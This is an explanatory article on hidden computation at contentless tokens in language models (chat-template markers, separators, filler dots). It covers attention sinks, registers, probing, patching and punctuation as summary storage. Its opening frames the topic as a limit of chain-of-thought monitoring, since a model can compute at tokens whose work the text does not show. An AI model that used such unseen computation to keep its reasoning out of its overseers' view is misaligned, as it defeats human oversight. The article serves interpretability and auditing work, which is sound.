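# Hidden computation at chat-template, separator and filler tokens

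## Chat templates and what can be computed at each token

Large language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many of the tokens in a conversation with a chatbot have no content. They mark who is speaking, end a turn or break a line, and in some experiments they are just a row of dots. The model runs the same calculation at these tokens as at all the others, and it can use the results when it processes later tokens. Hidden computation is processing at these tokens that affects the reply but is not visible in the text.

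The subject matters mainly because people often oversee these models by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and looking for signs of trouble. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) points out that this method is only as reliable as the assumption that the writing reflects the underlying computation. It adds that an auditor with access to the model's internal values can often decode what the text leaves out. The auditor still has to know which of the tokens without content do useful work that the text does not show. Most of them may do no useful work, since the model has to compute something at every token whether or not the result matters.

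### One exchange, token by token

Every conversation with a chat model contains some contentless tokens because the chat template adds them. The template is the fixed text and special tokens that wrap each message and mark who is speaking. A chat program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Before the model runs, software inserts the messages into the template and converts the result into one sequence of token numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, stresses that even with roles and messages, a chat model is still only continuing a sequence.

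The table shows the same short exchange in two templates. The first is the template of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models. The second is ChatML, the format on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*. Alibaba's Qwen models also use ChatML. The question comes from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and the reply is one word for simplicity. Descriptions replace the special tokens.

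| Position | Llama 3 | Position | ChatML, without a system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | begin-of-text marker | – | – |
| 2 | start-of-header marker | 1 | opening marker |
| 3 | "user" | 2 | "user" |
| 4 | end-of-header marker | – | – |
| 5 | two line breaks, as one token | 3 | line break |
| 6 | "What" | 4 | "What" |
| 7 | "is" | 5 | "is" |
| 8 | "France" | 6 | "France" |
| 9 | "'s" | 7 | "'s" |
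| 10 | "capital" | 8 | "capital" |
| 11 | "?" | 9 | "?" |
| 12 | end-of-turn marker | 10 | closing marker |
| – | – | 11 | line break |
| 13 | start-of-header marker | 12 | opening marker |
| 14 | "assistant" | 13 | "assistant" |
| 15 | end-of-header marker | – | – |
| 16 | two line breaks, as one token | 14 | line break |
| 17 | "Paris" | 15 | "Paris" |
| 18 | end-of-turn marker | 16 | closing marker |

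Role-delimiter tokens open or close a turn. Each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, however long it looks when printed. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the Llama 3 token IDs as 128006 and 128007 for the two header markers and 128009 for the end-of-turn marker. The words "user" and "assistant" are ordinary vocabulary entries, 882 and 78191, but Li and colleagues group them with the special tokens because they do the same structural job.

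Positions 13 to 16 of the Llama 3 column are the generation prompt, which the software adds to open the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The generation prompt and the end-of-turn marker at position 12 make up the post-instruction tokens, the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the first token of the reply. Llama 3 and ChatML both have five, because ChatML has no end-of-header marker but puts a line break between messages.

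These five tokens are a natural place to look for hidden computation. They come after everything the user has written and just before the model's first word, and they are the same in every conversation, so training has had many opportunities to give them a function. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong et al., 2025) reports that the safety mechanisms of many aligned models tend to be in the template region. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes its readings from two single positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which would be positions 11 and 16 here.

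Templates differ even between related models, so an auditor who counts positions from memory will get some of them wrong. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers. Meta renamed the header and end-of-turn markers in Llama 4. Hugging Face's guide gives Llama as an example of a model with no special tokens before the reply, which is true of Llama 2 but not Llama 3. Positions also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In a prompt that *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sets out piece by piece, "assistant" takes two tokens and each line break takes one, so nearly the same template yields seven post-instruction tokens. LFM3-Omni-2B, a model from Liquid AI, opens each of its turns with an empty reasoning block, which adds more contentless tokens before the first word. In a common error, the software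 adds the begin-of-text marker twice, which shifts every later token by one position. It is safest to print the token numbers for the exact model and prompt before measuring anything.

### What each position can draw on

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes something and adds the result, so the vector at each position works as a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

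$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes query, key and value vectors. It scores the query at position $i$ against the keys at other positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values.

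In the first equation, the list of inputs to attention stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones.

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every conversation that begins with the same marker and cannot hold information specific to this one. Positions 2 to 5 can attend only to the fixed opening of the template, so nothing computed there can depend on the user's question. The question mark at position 11 is the first token that can draw on the whole question, and positions 12 to 16 can also do so. The start-of-header marker occurs at both position 2 and position 13. The two copies start from the same vector and diverge only through attention, so any information about France at position 13 must have come from positions 6 to 12.

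The opening template cannot hold information about the user's message only because it comes before that message. Later template tokens can hold information about the text that precedes them. If there is a system message, the user header that follows can hold information about it, and in a second turn the user header can draw on the whole first exchange. Conversations in which the model uses tools have many such boundaries. In the format described on Meta's *Llama 3.1* page, each tool result has its own header and is followed by another assistant header. The restriction to earlier text also does not apply to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right, and let attention run in both directions. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* therefore treats the template tokens on both sides of the user's message as candidate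 sites.

For an ordinary model, the auditor's search space can be counted in cells, where a cell is the residual stream at one position after one layer. The prompt has 16 positions and the model has 32 layers, which makes 512 cells. The opening template accounts for 160 of them, which the auditor can exclude when studying what the model did with the user's message. The message itself accounts for 6 × 32 = 192, and the five post-instruction tokens account for the remaining 5 × 32 = 160. The model fills those last 160 cells before it produces the first word of the reply, and none of them are visible in the text.

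Four of those 160 can also be excluded, because the model doesn't use the final-layer vectors at positions 12 to 15. To choose the next token, it compares only the final vector at the last position with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, as *SpliTEE* (2026) explains for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 128,256 entries. Anything useful at positions 12 to 15 has to reach position 16, or some later token, through attention in a later layer.

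Later tokens draw on earlier positions through the KV cache, which stores the keys and values from those positions so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the cache is not a private memory, because it holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. Only the whiteboard carries over, but it need not show every calculation behind the words on it.

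What the model computes at a template token can be recomputed from the text of the conversation, so the end-of-turn marker cannot bring in a secret from outside it. But a reader may not be able to see the result in the text. The number 8,633 fixes its prime factors, 89 and 97, yet few people who read the number will see them. The software inserts the same template token every time, so the model cannot encode anything in its choice of words there, as it could in principle when writing its own reasoning. Anything it works out about the message at that token must lie in the residual stream and the cached keys and values.

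### Reading the cells and changing them

Three methods come up again and again in research on these cells. The France example will do for all of them, with invented results.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each token and layer. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 questions about countries, half asking for the capital and half for the currency, and records the residual stream vector at the last template token after layer 20 for each question. The auditor trains the probe on 800 vectors and tests it on the other 200. If it classifies 190 of them correctly, where guessing would get about 100, the vectors contain information about whether a question asks for the capital or the currency.

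The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output step, which normally turns the final vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, to a vector from a middle layer. At position 16 after layer 20, the ranking might begin with "Paris", which would suggest that the answer is present a dozen layers before the model has to produce it. A gibberish ranking would be only weak evidence that the answer is absent, because a middle layer may hold information in a form that the output step cannot decode.

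In activation patching, the auditor changes the model's activations instead of only reading them. The auditor runs the model on "What is Italy's capital?" and saves its activations, then runs it on the question about France and replaces the vector at one position and layer with the saved vector from the Italian run. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so the positions line up. If the reply changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that position and layer are a causally active site. Brauer and colleagues use a variant that swaps the cached keys and values at a chosen set of positions between two examples.

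Some patches are certain to work. Swapping the vector at position 8 before the first layer is the same as typing "Italy" into the question. Swapping the vector at position 16 after the last layer must change the reply, because the model computes the next word from that vector alone. The patches in between, at positions such as 12 or 13, are informative because the model could have replied without using those positions.

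### Decodable, used, or adding capacity

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a model "computes something" at a token, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that information can be decoded at a given token, which a probe or logit lens can show on held-out prompts. This is a weak claim, because attention spreads information about the question to all later tokens. A probe may well find the country at position 12 even if the model never retrieves it from there, since position 16 can attend directly to "France" at position 8.

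It is a stronger claim to say that the model uses the information, and supporting it requires a patch or some other intervention. A changed reply is good evidence of use, but an unchanged reply is harder to interpret because positions 13 to 15 may hold the same information and make up for the loss. The auditor should also patch the whole group at once before concluding that a token is idle.

The remaining claim is that the token adds computing capacity, letting the model do things it otherwise could not. Levy and colleagues note that each extra token raises the capacity of a single pass by a small fixed amount, whatever the token is. Testing whether the model turns this capacity into better answers requires comparing accuracy with and without the extra tokens, with no written reasoning in either case. Probes and patches cannot settle the question, because a model might route a decision through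 the end-of-turn marker on every prompt and still, had it been trained without that marker, make the same decision just as well one token later. A gain in accuracy also does not show what the extra tokens hold, so Brauer and colleagues, who study filler tokens such as dots before an answer, measure accuracy, decode the tokens' contents and run transplants as separate experiments.

Researchers can easily compare a model's performance with and without filler, because they can add or remove dots at will. Template tokens are harder to test this way. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, Llama 3's format has to be reproduced exactly for the model to work well, so a model that does worse without its assistant header may only be reacting to an unfamiliar prompt. Most of the evidence about template tokens will therefore concern what can be decoded from them and what the model uses.

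Attention weights are weak evidence that a model uses what it computes at a template token. The formula for the weights gives every permitted position more than zero, as Li and colleagues note, so every template token receives some attention whether or not it matters. Even a large share, such as half the attention in a layer, proves little, because some tokens are attention sinks, which receive a great deal of attention although their content is of little use to the tokens attending to them.

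## How to tell attention sinks and registers from working tokens

Ranking tokens by the attention they receive mostly turns up sinks. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 give the begin-of-text marker at least 80% of their attention on average. In the 405-billion-parameter version, 78% of the 16,128 heads do. The marker can't hold any information about the conversation because it comes before it.

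*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists the first token and strong delimiters among the typical sinks in language models. Template tokens resemble delimiters, and some are line breaks. An auditor who finds heavy attention on a template token therefore has to work out whether it is a sink or a place where the model has stored information.

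### Why a useless token can take most of the attention

A head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, its weight is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights always sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when none of them is relevant.

Suppose one token has a score of 6 and 50 others have a score of 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first token gets 403/453, or about 89% of the weight, and the others get about 0.22% each. Without the high-scoring token, they would get 2% each, and the head would add an average of 50 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream.

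The high-scoring token prevents this if its value vector is short. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.02. The sink then contributes 0.89 × 0.02, or about 0.018, and the other 50 tokens together contribute at most 0.11, so the head outputs very little.

It can switch back on without any change at the sink. If one of the 50 tokens now scores 9 instead of 0, it takes about 95% of the weight and the sink's share drops to 5%. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe this as a hidden gate. When the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is what it would have been without the sink, multiplied by

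$$G = 1 - a_{\text{sink}}$$

In the example, $G$ rises from 0.11 to 0.95. So the weight on a sink indicates how active the head is at the attending position, not what the sink contains. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several model families, and that setting it to exactly zero reduces performance very little.

### How first tokens and delimiters become sinks

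Sinks usually coincide with massive activations, which are values in a few residual-stream dimensions that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how one leads to the other.

The large values come from the MLP in one or two early layers. For a few dimensions, this network's output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s^\top \tilde{h})^2$$

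where $\tilde{h}$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so nothing happens to them. For those that do, doubling the component quadruples the output. The affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, which is why they spike together and in fixed ratios. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP separately. Block 4 adds the spikes and block 62 cancels them. In between they persist, because each block only adds to the residual stream and the later additions are far too small to matter.

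The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt, and training has produced matrices that move it towards $s$. Which token it is hardly matters. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary entry of seven models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them spiked. The same entries rarely spiked later in the text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that training had barely changed.

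Periods and line breaks also move towards $s$, but they become isolated from the text in a different way. Their starting vectors are unusually large after the early normalisation steps, which makes many heads at that position put most of their weight on the delimiter itself. This leaves the delimiter nearly as isolated as a first token, and the same process then moves it towards $s$.

Normalisation turns these spikes into sinks. Before attention reads a vector, the model rescales it to a standard length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, two of which are 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest around 1. Its length is about 2,237, and rescaling it to the standard length of 64 leaves the two spikes at 57 and 29 and everything else at about 0.03. In an ordinary token, where all the numbers are around 1, rescaling barely changes them, so the spikes make the rest of the vector about 35 times smaller than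 it would otherwise be. Two spiking tokens with quite different contents become almost the same vector, and Sun and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 among them in Llama 2 7B. Their keys are then nearly constant too, so a head can learn to match them in any prompt.

A delimiter comes after some text, so its residual stream may still hold information about that text in the other dimensions. A probe that rescales each dimension could decode this information even though the heads in the middle layers can read very little of it, so successful decoding would not by itself show that the model uses the information.

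Models differ in which tokens spike, and the begin-of-text marker has some effect of its own. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the token at position 16. The marker remained a sink in its new place, and the token now in first place also became one. In Llama 2 7B, the sink score at position 1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), removing the marker affects only the shallowest layers, and models that never had one also form a sink at the first position.

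In the ChatML format, a prompt starts with the opening marker instead of a begin-of-text marker, so the first opening marker will almost certainly be a sink. The same marker also opens the assistant's turn, but that copy may well not be a sink, so the auditor has to test the two separately.

### Over-mixing and dormant heads

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help a model keep positions distinct. Attention mixes vectors from different positions, and a deep model does this dozens of times. Too much mixing makes the vectors so alike that the model can no longer tell the positions apart. A head that gives most of its weight to a sink mixes very little, so sinks slow this process. To test this, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the begin-of-text marker.

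Their own training runs show a weakness in this test. They trained small models (about 120 million parameters) with the marker always first. Removing the marker afterwards cut the sink rate from 91% to almost zero, but it also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models no longer worked properly. A model trained without the marker turned the first word into a sink and reached a loss of 2.70. Gemma's vectors may have become less stable partly because Gemma had always had the marker and depended on it.

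The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction. Barbero and colleagues tested the second by training small models at several context lengths, and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at longer lengths. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, however, between 42% and 46% of heads were sinks whether the longest training context was 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. The share fell to 13% when the training loss counted only predictions from position 1,024 onwards. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when the nearby text is enough. The role of context length is unsettled, and the difference in model size may explain part of the disagreement.

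In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) first studied a single attention head in a one-layer model trained on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one followed a fixed table of probabilities. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The MLP learned the table and the attention head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else, it attended to the beginning-of-sequence marker, which had the shortest value vector. Switching the head off ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

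Their analysis of training explains why the two properties appear together. Where the head doesn't help, adding an ordinary value vector makes the prediction worse, so training moves attention to whichever token has the least harmful value vector. As that token gets more attention, its value vector can do more harm, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified version of the model, the marker's attention score grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ over training time $t$. With a vocabulary of 64 characters and an attention score that is already large, the marker's value vector shrinks to about an eighth of its initial length. What remains adds the same amount to every character's output score, which does not change the prediction. Replacing softmax with a function that can return zero removed both the sink and the shrinking.

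The same pattern appears in full-size models. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Some heads are dormant nearly everywhere. Fu and colleagues cite two studies in which models kept their accuracy with more than a quarter of their heads switched off.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters to predict either every token or only the answer at the end. Attention to the first token averaged 32% in the models that predicted every token and 5% in those that predicted only the answer, with almost the same accuracy. This is weak support for the idea that sinks form because heads must produce some output at positions where they have nothing to add, since the models were tiny and one of the three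 every-token runs had hardly any sink.

In both the over-mixing and dormant-head accounts, a head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the begin-of-text marker. They call it a real-world example of the task Guo and colleagues invented. In the over-mixing account, attending to a sink helps keep the whole network stable, while in the dormant-head account it helps when a single head has nothing useful to add. These reasons could both apply, and neither requires the sink to hold any information about the prompt.

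### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of square patches, with no punctuation to act as sinks, so some patches become sinks instead. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that a few patches, mostly in plain background areas, had much longer vectors than the rest. These vectors held less information about the patch's own appearance and position than ordinary ones, and more about the image as a whole. The model had apparently reused expendable patches as scratch space.

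To fix this, they added a few learned tokens, called register tokens, that correspond to no patch and that the model discards at the end. With registers, the patches no longer developed such long vectors. The attention maps became cleaner, and the models did somewhat better at tasks that need an accurate reading of every patch, such as dividing an image into objects. The behaviour does not disappear, however, because Guo and colleagues note that a token added for this purpose still shows the extreme values.

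Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* that registers reduce the number of these tokens but do not remove every artifact from the model's output. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, typically two or three of the 256 patches become massive. When Lu and colleagues masked those patches, others became massive and became sinks in their place, in a roughly fixed order. Removing one sink and seeing no change is therefore poor evidence that the model can do without sinks. Masking the whole group modestly improved performance on several tasks.

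A register that summarises an image and a sink that holds almost no information can look alike, because both have unusual vectors and receive a lot of attention. Models in which a language model processes the output of a vision transformer can contain both. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) converted the vision transformer's sink tokens into words and got terms for the main object in the picture, such as "cat" or "person". Ordinary image patches yielded far fewer relevant words.

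However, those tokens are not necessarily sinks for the language model. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model makes little use of them and uses other image tokens as sinks. These sink tokens are almost the same for every image, with similarities above 0.95 even before the first layer. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues found that image tokens of this second kind have the same massive activations as sinks in text. They suggest that multimodal models inherit the behaviour from the language models they start from. Classifying an image token therefore requires knowing in which part of the model it acts as a sink and whether its contents change with the image.

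### Sinks without spikes, and models without sinks

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The table shows some of their results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of heads that use the first token as a sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
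|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |

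The second and third designs keep the sinks but lose most of the massive activations. The fourth has activations ten times larger than the standard model's but far fewer sinks. An auditor who looks for sinks by searching for huge values will therefore miss some in certain models, and may flag tokens that aren't sinks.

The gates show that the model used the sinks to turn down heads. When each head has a gate that depends on the input, the model almost stops using the first token for this purpose, and its predictions are just as good. A fixed gate does not help, because it cannot open at one position and close at the next. A single gate shared by all heads helps only partly, because at any position some heads need to be active while others don't. Rizwan and colleagues quote similar figures that Qiu and colleagues obtained with a 15-billion-parameter model. A gate on each head cut average attention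 to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a shared gate reduced the massive activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

Some current models have one of these mechanisms built in. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as Fu and colleagues explain, the softmax denominator includes an extra term with a learned sink parameter $b$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k} + e^{b}}$$

With $b = 6$ and the 50 tokens at score 0 from the earlier example, the tokens together get 11% of the weight. The other 89% is assigned to no token, so no token has to serve as the sink. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among the models that use one of these two designs. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has gated attention in 24 of its 93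 layers and linear attention in the other 69.

In GPT-OSS, heavy attention to a template token is stronger evidence that a head is using the token than it is in Llama 3, because heads in GPT-OSS have another way to output almost nothing. In a gated model, the attention weights still sum to one, but a head can put 90% of its weight on one token and pass on almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' model was 0.116. Anyone reading attention maps from such a model should multiply the weights by the gate first.

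### Whether the first token is inert

Yoo, Jang and Chung argue in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) that sinks carry information that shapes the model's output, contrary to the view that they are empty. In models that take in video, sound and text, they set the largest dimension of the sinks' key vectors to zero. Attention to the sinks dropped sharply, and the models answered fewer questions correctly. Adding information to the sink tokens improved the answers.

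These experiments show that the models depend on the sinks and that sinks can be made to carry something useful, but not that a sink normally holds information about the input. A key vector determines how much attention a token attracts, so damaging a sink's key breaks the mechanism that keeps heads dormant. This would lower accuracy even if the sink were the same for every video. Fu and colleagues tested the question more directly by zeroing the first token's value vector, since heads pass on the contents of values, and found that this did little harm.

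In an ordinary text model, the first token can't hold information about the rest of the input, because the causal mask hides everything after it. The same is true in a multimodal model if the first token is a text marker and the image comes later. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the marker's vector hardly varies between inputs in two Qwen models that handle images. A later sink can draw on everything before it. An image token can hold even more, because attention in a vision encoder usually runs in all directions, so one patch can summarise the whole picture before the language model receives it. Much of the dispute about sinks arises because the two sides mean different ones.

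Zhu and colleagues then changed the attention mask at one layer so that the first token could attend to everything after it while the model processed the prompt. The first token's vector then identified which of 500 inputs it came from 68% of the time in one Qwen model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% by chance. The change also raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four text benchmarks to 60.9, from 56.2 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. They chose the layer separately for each benchmark, using a tenth of the data, and they mention that Yoo and colleagues got only marginal gains from a similar mask change on its own. Even so, the result shows that later tokens can use content at the first position when there is any. The first token also received less attention once it held content, by 52 percentage points in one Qwen model and by 2 in Llama.

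The first token can still be essential without holding any information about the conversation. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to implicit parameters, constants that the model keeps at a token instead of in its weights. Removing such a constant can severely degrade a model's performance, as it did in Barbero and colleagues' training runs.

### A checklist for idle tokens

Four measurements separate idle tokens from working ones. None is sufficient alone, and the last carries the most weight.

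1. Measure the attention received. For each head, average the weight that later positions give the token. Totals are misleading, because early tokens have more positions after them. Su and colleagues describe a rule that flags a token whose total is, for example, more than 1,000 times the mean total. The weights at each position sum to one, so the mean total is always exactly 1, and no token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer can meet that threshold. High attention is a reason to investigate a token, but low attention does not prove it idle, since a single head may be enough to retrieve what it holds.

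2. Measure the value norm, which is the length of the value vector. It is best to take it after the head's output matrix, as Guo and colleagues do, because that is what reaches the residual stream. Multiply it by the attention weight and by the gate, if the model has one, and compare the result with other tokens in the same head. A sink with 89% of the weight and a value norm of 0.02 contributes less than a token with 2% of the weight and a norm of 1.

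3. Measure the variation across inputs. Run a few hundred different conversations and record the token's vector in each. Zhu and colleagues take the average distance from the mean vector and divide it by the length of the mean. A result near zero at every layer suggests that the token holds nothing specific to the conversation. The auditor should repeat this with the keys and values, because a massive activation can dominate the raw vector and hide variation in the other dimensions. Variation alone is no proof of work.

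4. Measure the effect of ablation and patching. Ablation means deleting the token's contents, for instance by setting its cached keys and values to zero. The auditor should do this as well as patching in contents from other conversations, first for single tokens and then for the whole group. If ablation does damage and patching with a wide range of conversations does none, the model needs the token as a constant and not for anything it has computed about the text. If patching changes the reply in line with the other conversation, the token is a working one, even if it looks like a sink on the other three measures.

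## Checking whether punctuation stores a summary of earlier text

A comma or period can get attention because it is a sink. Another hypothesis is that heads in the earlier layers gather a clause's meaning at the punctuation mark that ends it, and later tokens attend to that mark instead of the clause's words. In "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the comma would hold something like "John dislikes parties". When the model later has to predict how John feels about an invitation, a head could get this from one position instead of three.

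Punctuation could plausibly store a summary of earlier text, since a comma comes after the whole clause and has little meaning of its own to represent. But both explanations predict heavy attention to punctuation, so attention maps cannot distinguish between them.

### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from every layer into one vector $e_i$ and gave it to a copy of the model, which they trained to write out the text before that token. The token's score is

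$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the earlier text is easy to recover. On Wikipedia passages, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest.

This is evidence that information can be decoded at punctuation, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted tokens from two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of their four models. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and".

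| Deleted | MMLU, Llama 3 8B | MMLU, Mistral 7B | BABILong, Llama 3 8B | BABILong, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| Stopwords | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |

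Across all four models, deleting punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong. The summary hypothesis predicts this larger loss on long texts.

Deletion also damages the text, which could itself lower accuracy. Without periods, the facts in BABILong run into the prose around them, and the models have seen little writing like this in training. To address this, Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to delete stopwords and punctuation only where the meaning would survive (last row of the table), and accuracy still fell in every case. But prose missing some of its articles and commas is still odd, even if a person can follow it. On BABILong, GPT-4o's selective deletions also hurt Mistral slightly more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark did, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B (30.8% accuracy against 32.2%). If the damage came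 from lost storage, deleting fewer tokens should have hurt less. Perhaps GPT-4o changed the long passages in other ways.

### Hiding the words and keeping the separators

A better check leaves the text intact and restricts what later tokens can attend to. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets each token attend only to the first three tokens, the nearest 256 tokens and every earlier separator, with nine kinds of separator including periods, commas and line breaks. A period can still attend to its whole sentence, which normally lies within the 256-token window. A token 600 positions later can attend to that period but not to the words before it. The model can then drop those words from its KV cache, which saves memory.

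Chen and colleagues applied this pattern to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. The model used written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Memory is the share of the normal KV cache in use.

| Distant tokens the model can attend to | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K memory | MMLU accuracy | MMLU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.3% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| Separators | 77.2% | 47% | 64.7% | 45% |
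| Every fourth token | 72.3% | 49% | 62.9% | 53% |
| Every fifth token | 70.4% | 46% | 62.3% | 50% |
| None, but 380 nearby tokens | 71.4% | 48% | 63.4% | 53% |

Separators preserved accuracy better than an equal or larger number of other tokens, so something about them matters, but it isn't clear how much they had to store. The GSM8K prompts began with eight worked examples and averaged roughly 1,000 tokens, judging by the share of the cache that a 256-token window took up. The problem and the solution so far would usually fit in that window, so the separators mainly had to preserve information from the worked examples. The model may need little from those beyond the format of an answer.

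Attention sinks could also explain part of the gap. If some heads use periods as sinks, hiding the periods would disturb those heads even if the periods stored no information. The first three tokens remain available as sinks in every row of the table, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Chen and colleagues also report that the model can usually find a sentence hidden in a long document after it loses access to that sentence's words. But in the Llama 3 version of this test, the first two and last two layers kept full attention, so later tokens could still attend to the hidden sentence directly.

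Chen and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch under the restriction. With a window of 128 tokens, it scored 33.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The ordinary model scored 33.3% but used about three times as much memory. With a window of 64 tokens, the restricted model scored 29.0%, compared with 26.7% for a model with the same window and no access to distant separators. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the restriction for a few hundred steps brought its GSM8K score to 77.6%.

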